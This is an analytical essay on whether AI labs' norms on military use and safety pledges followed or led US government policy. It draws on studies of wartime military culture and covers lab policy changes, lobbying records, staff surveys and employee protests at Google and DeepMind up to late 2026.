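Desch's main objection in *Culture Clash* is that cultural theorists often choose cases in which realist theories predict the same behaviour, so the cases cannot show that culture adds anything to the explanation. The objection has some force here. Germany had a weak surface fleet and faced an island that depended on imports, so it had good reason to value submarines, and Britain had good reason to want them restricted. After France fell, bombing was one of the few ways Britain could strike Germany at all. Each side also knew that the other could retaliate if it used gas.

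Legro did not include fear of retaliation among his rival explanations. He left out deliberate strategic calculation because he was studying escalation that neither state wanted. His seven matches therefore show that culture did better than friction, the security dilemma and traditional organisation theory, but not that it did better than every explanation based on interest.

He does answer some of the realist argument case by case. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's main expected enemy was Japan, which was very vulnerable to attacks on its trade. Britain could not afford the battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, and submarines were cheaper, yet the navy never seriously considered using them for a blockade. If the navy had been guided by strategic interest alone, it would at least have studied the idea.

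Legro's best evidence on gas concerns incidents that officials played down. In December 1943 a German bomb hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas contributed to many deaths among soldiers and civilians, and the Allies censored medical reports to conceal the cause. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliation might have exposed India to gas attacks. Legro concedes that this decision was based on British interests. But British commanders still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. The British army had disliked gas since the First World War, when its use brought civilian chemists into military affairs, and the RAF did not want gas to displace explosives in its bombers.

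Legro's *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996) replies more generally that states form preferences before they deal with one another, so a theory that starts with their dealings leaves those preferences unexplained. Culture could influence what Britain wanted from bombing even if German power later limited what Britain could get. In 1999, John Duffield, Theo Farrell and Richard Price disputed Desch's account of cultural theories and his standards for judging them.

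Desch still thought culture might explain why states adapt late to new conditions, why some act against their interests and suffer for it, and what states do when their circumstances do not point to one clear choice. This last situation may be common in AI policy. For example, a government's goal of having its labs lead the world does not settle how much testing a model needs before release.

### Two French agencies and their reactors

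Armed services mostly use weapons that others design. Nuclear agencies are closer to AI labs because their own staff develop the technology. The historian Gabrielle Hecht studied two of them in *The Radiance of France* (1998), using archives and interviews with engineers and workers. The French state owned both the atomic energy commission, the CEA, and the electricity utility, EDF. In the 1950s both began building gas-cooled reactors fuelled with natural uranium, but they built them differently.

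The CEA designed its reactors at Marcoule mainly to make plutonium, with electricity as a secondary product. EDF designed its reactors at Chinon mainly to generate electricity at a cost that could eventually compete with conventional power stations. The CEA also gave leading private firms broad responsibility for construction, while EDF divided the work into many contracts so that its own engineers kept control of the design. Hecht linked these choices to two ideas of how to serve France. CEA leaders associated national greatness with nuclear capability and strong private firms, while EDF's engineers thought a nationalised company should direct industry in the public interest.

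The two agencies' different reactors are weaker evidence of culture's influence than their different contracts. The state had given the agencies different jobs, which could help explain the reactors, since a utility has to consider the price of electricity. But either agency could have done its job with the other's method of contracting.

Hecht also found that the CEA built reactors suited to producing plutonium for weapons before any French government had openly decided to make a bomb. Part of the work was therefore already done when ministers came to decide, which supports the view that an institution's own aims influence national policy. But ministers could still overrule their engineers. In 1969 the government abandoned the gas-cooled design, which the CEA had championed, for a type of reactor developed in the United States, though EDF's managers had by then come to favour the change.

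### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began fieldwork in 1987 among the staff of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. He had been an anti-nuclear activist and wanted to know how the scientists came to terms with their work. Secrecy rules kept him out of the areas where they worked, so he interviewed them and observed life in the surrounding town.

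In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson reported that the scientists included conservatives as well as liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. They shared the conviction that nuclear weapons existed to prevent war and that designing them was therefore ethical. New staff acquired this conviction gradually as they learned the work. Nuclear tests played a large part, and Gusterson compared them to initiation rites. A scientist who took a design to a successful test gained standing among colleagues and became more confident that people could control such weapons.

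Gusterson's findings help explain how a laboratory can maintain a norm among people who disagree about politics. They do not establish where the norm came from, because Livermore's belief in deterrence was also American policy, and he did not compare Livermore with a laboratory under another government. The state could stop the practice that sustained the belief, as Congress did when it suspended nuclear tests in 1992, although the weapons laboratories had long argued against a ban.

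### Differences between armed services and AI labs

A government has less authority over a private lab than over an armed service, whose commanders it can replace. If a service's culture could frustrate Hitler's explicit order on the first day of a war with Britain, a private company's culture could presumably resist a government at least as well. But Legro notes that armed forces have no domestic competitors, so they can keep an ineffective or costly habit for decades. A lab that does the same may lose customers and investors to a rival. So it is unclear whether the wartime cases overstate or understate how much a lab's own norms matter.

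According to Legro, an organisation has most influence over a government's decisions when it has a monopoly on the relevant expertise, its work is complex, and there is little time to act. Frontier labs clearly meet the complexity condition. They hold much of the expertise, but several firms share it, so a government can ask one firm about another's claims. Governments usually have more time to act than in the summer of 1940, although they could again have little time if a model is already in use during a military operation.

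The armed services in these cases were also much older than any AI lab. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so many of their founders still work there. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell a settled culture from the views of the people in charge.

Officers who disliked a restriction in 1939 could lobby their superiors, or disobey and call it a mistake. An AI lab can also openly refuse a contract or sue. Open refusals leave dated records of what the lab was asked to do and how it answered, whereas Legro had to infer Lemp's reasons from Lemp's training and implausible excuse.

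## Lab policies and lobbying set beside US policy

Governments and labs date their published policies, so an outsider can check whether a lab changed its rules before or after its government changed its policy. We would expect the government to have moved first if the state-led account is right, and the labs to have moved first if the lobbying account is right.

### The federal record since 2023

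President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to report their safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to draw up a plan for American dominance in AI, and the White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July.

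In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic later refused this demand. The June 2026 order on assessing frontier models before release moved somewhat toward more oversight.

The armed forces' interest in AI changed much less in January 2025 than Washington's willingness to regulate developers. On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration told defence and intelligence agencies in a national security memorandum to adopt frontier models faster, with an accompanying list of forbidden uses. A lab deciding whether to sell to the military therefore had a willing customer under both presidents.

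| Date | Federal government | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2018 | | Google rules out AI for weapons and some surveillance |
| 19 September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report safety tests | |
| 10 January 2024 | | OpenAI removes its general ban on military use |
| 15 October 2024 | | Anthropic widens an exception in its scaling policy for careless rivals |
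| 24 October 2024 | Biden's memorandum speeds up military adoption | |
| 4 November 2024 | | Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | |
| 4 February 2025 | | Google removes its weapons and surveillance pledge |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | |
| 9 January 2026 | Department of War's AI strategy | |
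| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| June 2026 | Trump asks for up to 30 days to assess new models | |

### How four labs changed their rules

Google wrote its 2018 principles under pressure from its own staff. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven and dozens had resigned. The principles then listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google kept other military work open, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Because of the pledge, Google would not pursue certain types of government contracts, as Greene (2018) told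 customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*.

OpenAI was the first of the four labs to loosen its rules. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy forbade "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that the company deleted the second phrase without announcement while rewriting the whole page. The new policy still forbade users to harm people or "develop or use weapons". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told the outlet that this left room to support military operations, as long as the work was not weapons development in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the policy now emphasised compliance with the law more than safety, and pointed out that much military activity is lawful. Two years later, the Department of War refused to accept any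 limit other than lawfulness.

Meta's licence for its Llama models also forbade military use and espionage. Llama's weights are public, however, so anyone can download and alter the models. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot from Llama 2. Its intended uses included intelligence analysis and command decision-making, according to GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Three days after the Reuters report, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama.

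AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) notes that this appeared to contravene Meta's own policy, which Clegg's announcement did not mention. The Reuters story may have affected the date of the announcement, but it probably did not prompt the decision, because Clegg named 14 partner companies and Meta is unlikely to have signed them all up in three days. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta gave similar access to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Meta had previously forbidden military use and now forbade it only outside that alliance, so American foreign policy seems to have influenced which countries Meta exempted, whatever led it to change the policy.

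Google removed its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). The post, *Responsible AI*, commits Google to staying consistent with international law and to assessing whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 Google had applied a similar test to AI in general but ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Under the new text, a weapons project could in principle pass the test.

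Google was working with the Pentagon again well before it changed its published principles. A letter of objection from Senator Markey's office cites a 2021 *Wired* article on the company's renewed interest in Pentagon work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for cloud computing worth up to $9 billion. This did not necessarily break Google's 2018 pledge, which allowed much military work. But a study that dated Google's shift by the change in its principles would place it under Trump, although the shift had begun under Biden at the latest.

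### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change was about when to stop, while the other three were about who may use a model and for what. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to having stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

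Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, the company promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against nonbinding safety goals. At higher capability levels, the old policy required protection against model theft by most state-backed hackers. The new policy makes this a recommendation to the industry.

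The company still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. "Highly capable" roughly means able to do, or greatly speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

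Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote the policy with that case in mind. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the exception for rivals to the first version of the policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic had given itself a way out of the pledge three weeks before Trump's election. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges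 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new version at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep, and noted that it had lowered none of its existing safeguards. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports. If Williams and Freund are right about the pause, Anthropic gave up a stated norm that it might never have practised. Its text changed sharply in February 2026 while its safeguards stayed the same, whereas Google's practice had changed years before its text did.

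Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the pressures behind that drift act through the same processes. Even proof that a lab had fully followed its policy would therefore not settle whether its norms had weakened. Lab policies also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months, so a researcher who compares only major versions could attribute a change to the wrong event.

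### The reasons the labs gave

OpenAI first told The Intercept that it wanted principles "both easy to remember and apply". It then added that it wished to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed such work. The second reason explains the deletion better, because the deleted phrase was only three plain words, which OpenAI could have kept in a more readable policy.

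Clegg wrote that Meta, as an American company, wanted to "play its part to support the safety, security and economic prosperity of America". He also wanted American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". He cited an international declaration on responsible military use of AI that the US government launched in 2023.

When Google explained the update to its principles, it referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. A year later, its explanation no longer mentioned geopolitics. Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of the technology.

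Anthropic gave the most detailed explanation, listing three difficulties when it announced version 3.0: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the country had "an anti-regulatory political climate", and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. One executive told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

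| Change | Names US government policy? | Names rivals? | Names China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Names a Pentagon agency as a partner, but no policy | No | No |
| Meta, November 2024 | Yes, a declaration on military AI | Yes, foreign open models | Yes |
| Google, February 2025 | No | Only a "global competition" | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, slow federal action and hostility to regulation | Yes, other frontier developers | No |

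The table is weak evidence of motive because companies choose reasons they expect their audience to accept. Reasons that embarrass the company giving them deserve more trust, such as Anthropic's admission that part of its original plan had failed and OpenAI's second explanation, which made its first look incomplete. Meta and Google risked little by appealing to democracy and national security in a country where both are popular.

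### Which came first

Of the four changes, OpenAI's came a little over a year before the federal shift of January 2025, and Meta's came 11 weeks before it, on the day before the election that returned Trump to office. Google's came 15 days after the shift and Anthropic's 13 months after. Trump's deregulation therefore does not explain why OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules, and for Google it explains the date of the new text better than the direction of the company's business.

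Military demand, which a defender of the state-led account could cite, was there all along, so it cannot by itself explain why labs refused it in one year and accepted it in another. The Pentagon wanted Google's help in 2018, but Google withdrew. In November 2023 the deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, called AI central to military innovation, although she also said that most available systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 may better explain Meta's decision, which came 11 days later. But Clegg did not mention the memorandum, and Meta's partnerships were probably under way before it appeared.

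The order of events fits the market account somewhat better. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. In the same week that November, Meta opened Llama to defence agencies and Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to them through Palantir, an arrangement described in *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Google followed three months later, when several competitors were already selling what it had promised not to sell. But Google could equally have been copying companies that it thought knew better, and the dates cannot distinguish imitation from fear of losing business. Nor can they show whether officials applied pressure privately, because a phone call leaves no public record.

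Anthropic's case fits none of the accounts neatly. It dropped its pause pledge, though there is no public sign that anyone in the federal government asked it to. That same week, it refused the Pentagon's demand to end two usage restrictions. Anthropic says federal policy still contributed to its decision to drop the pledge, because the lack of regulation left its rivals free to continue development. A government can apparently weaken a lab's norms by not regulating, if the lab cares what its competitors do.

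The stricter norms also came early. Anthropic's first scaling policy preceded Biden's order by six weeks, though Anthropic and six other companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July. Google's pledge dates from Trump's first term, when no federal rule required one. But these are only a few changes, all of which drew attention. The list omits any labs that kept their policies through the same years, and those labs would be evidence against the market account.

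### What the labs asked for in the AI Action Plan

The White House invited comments on its planned AI policy in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent proposals in March, four months before the plan appeared, so readers can compare their requests with the final plan.

| Proposal | Made by | Text adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly: agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
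| Protect training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Absent |
| Keep and strengthen federal testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic | Largely adopted, through a renamed testing centre in the Commerce Department |
| Tighten controls on chip exports to China | Anthropic | Partly: better enforcement and controls on more chipmaking parts |
| Ease export rules for friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | Adopted in spirit: a programme to export American chips, models and software together |
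| Build more power supply for data centres | All three | Adopted, without Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 |
| Make it easier for agencies to buy AI | All three | Adopted |
| Raise security at labs and data centres | Anthropic | Partly: security standards for data centres and sharing of threat information |
| Track AI's effects on the economy | Anthropic | Adopted, through studies by statistical agencies |

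The labs got much of what they wanted, but most of the close matches between their proposals and US policy are poor evidence that they influenced it. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, so he needed little persuasion from three AI companies to build power stations. When the government invited proposals, it also asked how to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements, so a lab that listed such requirements was providing what the government had requested.

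How much a match reveals about lobbying depends on what the government would have done anyway. Suppose successful lobbying makes adoption certain. If a measure had an 80% chance of adoption without lobbying, seeing it adopted multiplies the odds that lobbying worked by 1.25 (1/0.8). If the chance was 10%, the odds rise tenfold. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the proposals that went against the administration's inclinations are the most useful to examine.

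Federal testing is perhaps the best example. Early in 2025 the administration seemed unenthusiastic about the AI Safety Institute it had inherited from Biden, and Anthropic argued for keeping its work. The institute survived under a new name with more emphasis on national security. But OpenAI also wanted a federal partner for voluntary testing, as did officials who worked on security, so Anthropic cannot take sole credit. Chip exports are a counterexample. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the government imposed them in April. In July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume sales.

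The campaign against state AI laws is the sequence of events that best supports the lobbying account. OpenAI and Google asked for federal action in March 2025. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The Action Plan offered a weaker substitute three weeks later, and in December Trump issued his order to challenge the laws in court. The administration thus kept pursuing an aim that OpenAI and Google had stated early, even after the Senate rejected it. But investors and other technology companies wanted the same thing, and Trump's AI order of January 2025 had already treated regulation as an obstacle. The labs also disagreed with each other, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban.

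### Lobbying, campaign money and state laws

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies have to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 for 2023 and $720,000 for 2024. Each reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta reported over $24 million for 2024 and about $26 million for 2025, but those totals cover every subject it lobbies on, from taxes to children's online safety.

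Federal lobbying filings list bills and agencies but not the position a company took, and they leave out lobbying in the states. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts in 2025 while disagreeing about state regulation, so the totals don't show whose views prevailed. Both companies' federal lobbying grew sharply after 2023, by which time Biden's order was already in place, and the $540,000 they spent between them in 2023 is too little to explain the government's approach to regulation that year. Their executives had other ways to be heard, including invitations to the White House and to Senate hearings.

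Campaign money is now much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that favours one national framework over separate state laws. Federal election filings also show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, in the second half of 2025. These were personal gifts, not OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. It dropped its pause pledge 12 days later. Williams and Freund argue that if rivals' behaviour is the core problem, Anthropic should by its own logic press harder for regulation, and the donation does some of this.

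The labs also took different positions on state laws, though they faced the same federal policy. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that had made comparable federal or European commitments as complying with state rules. In December, a little over a week after Trump's order against state regulation, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of it but still preferred a national standard.

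Labs may have more influence here through example than through money. Anthropic says its scaling policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind such policies informed the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. This claim is in Anthropic's interest, but Williams and Freund, who work at a research organisation, also describe these frameworks as a foundation for the three sets of rules. They count 11 other companies with such a framework. In this instance a norm began in a lab, spread to its competitors and then became law, so influence ran in the direction the lobbying account predicts.

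Laws like California's SB 53 may require little that labs were not already doing. SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to them. It did not prevent Anthropic from removing its pause pledge five months after the governor signed the law. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts such separations, but this one does not prove decoupling, since Anthropic has explained it openly and its staff may well follow both documents.

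### National narratives

In *How national narratives drive AI policy* (August 2026), Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues argue that differences in AI policy between the United States, China and the European Union reflect national narratives as well as economic interests and technical disagreements. They define a national narrative as a collective story, rooted in history, about a people's identity and the proper role of government in technology. They also argue that competing narratives cause tensions between pairs of governments, which then hold up wider agreements. For cooperation, they recommend narrow technical subjects on which governments share practical needs.

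A national narrative is similar to strategic culture, and both change too slowly to explain the reversal in American policy between October 2023 and January 2025. A national narrative might explain why the EU has regulated AI more heavily than the United States has under either president, but a simpler explanation is that Europe has no large labs to object.

Americans also have more than one story about AI. *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes one camp that wants to slow development and act collectively, and another that sees a race between nations in which America has to beat China. These stories lead to conflicting policies. A president can choose the story that suits his programme, so the stories may limit which policies sound reasonable without determining which one he adopts.

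The labs also had a choice in how to justify their policy changes. Meta's Nick Clegg and Google cited national competition to explain why they were opening their models to military work, while Anthropic cited collective risk to explain why it would no longer promise to stop development unilaterally. OpenAI, which changed its policy before any of them, said it wanted to make the policy more readable and did not mention a race.

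## What people inside labs think and do

Company leaders wrote the policies and hired the lobbyists, but on the lab-led account, what staff will accept limits what those leaders can agree to. Surveys can show what staff believe, but respondents risk little by answering. Resigning, or signing a petition under one's own name, is better evidence that someone will make sacrifices for a norm.

### Surveys from 2019 to 2021

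Three surveys recorded the views of AI researchers and software engineers before ChatGPT existed and before labs sold models for classified military work. Many lab employees joined later, so the surveys are not a guide to current opinion.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. One question asked how much they trusted each of several organisations that might strongly shape advanced AI to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar 2018 survey. The researchers trusted the European Union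 (1.98) and the United Nations (1.74) much more than the American military. They also trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook or the Chinese tech companies.

A survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, found a friendlier attitude to the military (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies between March and May 2020, but only 160 (4%) replied. The main question was whether they "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive about working on an AI project" with Department of Defense funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

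One of the two surveys sampled conference authors, many of them in universities, and the other sampled company staff. The surveys also asked about different things. A "Department of Defense project" could be anything from payroll software to a weapon, and both surveys found that opinion depends heavily on the kind of project.

| Proposed military work | Survey | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it |
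| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing to work on it |
| Logistics | Zhang and colleagues | 6% strongly opposed to researchers doing it |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | Zhang and colleagues | 20% strongly opposed |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly opposed |

The headset figure represents 8 of 19 people. Even if those 19 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 67%.

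Nonresponse is a bigger problem. The true share strongly opposed to lethal autonomous weapons would be about 93% if everyone who did not answer Zhang and colleagues was strongly opposed, and about 10% if none of them were. Neither extreme is likely. CSET's response rate hardly changed when it tried an invitation that did not mention defence or national security, so the topic probably did not put many people off. But the people who replied may still have had different views from those who did not.

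For the third survey, the think tank RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. ExecutiveGov reports that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. More than 75% of every group surveyed saw China and Russia as serious threats, so some engineers must have held both views.

Evidence on Chinese researchers is thinner. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to people of many nationalities, but so few respondents worked in China that they were left out of the results on trust in militaries. The researchers could only compare respondents by where they had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in China trusted both Chinese and Western tech companies more than those who had studied in the US did. They also rated the risks of US-China competition as slightly more important (2.26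 out of 3, against 1.90), but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a Chinese graduate working in California may think quite differently from engineers at Chinese companies such as Alibaba, whose views matter most here.

### Petitions from Project Maven to 2026

More than 3,000 Google employees signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, according to Zhang and colleagues. They made up about 3.5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 85,000 employees at the time. They wanted Google to leave the project, and management agreed not to renew the 18-month contract. When Zhang and colleagues asked others in the profession about the decision a year later, 59% supported it and 9% opposed it.

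Microsoft employees had less success the same year when they asked their company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Aiken and colleagues note that Microsoft kept its bid in and won the contract in October 2019.

Google responded more harshly in 2024, when employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It fired US employees who had protested, as HR NEWS recounts in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

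The next large protest was about another company's contract. In late February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on 27 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* put the count a day later at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total later approached a thousand.

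OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks (Fortune, 2026). At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder.

On 27 April, while Google was still negotiating, more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The employees argued that Google would have to take the Pentagon's word for how it used the company's models, because Google could not monitor them on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified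 military work*.

Google signed the agreement within days. It said it was "proud" to support national security, as quoted in Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. A spokeswoman added that the company still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to traeai. Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees by then, so the signers made up about 0.3% of the workforce, less than a tenth of the share in 2018.

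### A union drive and resignations at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London then tried a different method, asking Google on 5 May 2026 to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the CWU members who voted backed the bid. The union would represent about 1,000 people, but no vote of all of them had taken place, so the 98% figure doesn't show how many of them supported the bid.

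The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. After the talks, staff felt that management was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

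*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers were preparing for a union vote of about 1,200 DeepMind staff. Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues a union can negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. If management is right, staff could win the vote and still have no legal right to bargain over military work.

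A few people left instead. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who had worked on electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she had stopped working in April by using sick leave and holiday. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) mentions a second researcher's departure and a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to.

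In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. There have been no publicly known resignations or threats to resign on that scale at DeepMind. Most staff may have stayed because Google did not announce that it would build such weapons, but it is also much easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to do it.

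### Why protest stopped working at Google

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. This may explain why so few of Alphabet's staff signed in 2026, but it fits DeepMind less well. Steinhorn's interviewees said that the London researchers are hard to replace and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, yet Google went ahead with the contract.

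The firings of 2024 may also have frightened people, which would make them less likely to sign and more likely to stay anonymous if they did. The share of staff who signed did fall, and about half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. But the firings also made an activist of at least one person, Liguori, who first heard of Project Nimbus because of them and later joined the union drive.

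Staff may also have come to see China as more dangerous and military work as more justified. CSET asked people what would make them more willing to work on a Pentagon project. Among those already positive about such work, 40% chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% of those who were negative. Growing alarm about China would therefore have encouraged people who had no objection more than it converted opponents. This alarm could explain why few people joined the protests, but none of the three surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show whether opinion changed.

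The workforce may have changed through people joining and leaving, without anyone changing their mind. Some of CSET's respondents said that concerns about working with the department had influenced where they worked. Several objectors resigned from Google in 2018, and later recruits could see that it was selling to the Pentagon again. Objectors still joined, however, including Liguori in 2023. Comparing how often staff hired before and after 2018 signed the 2026 letters would test this explanation, but only Google has the necessary employment records.

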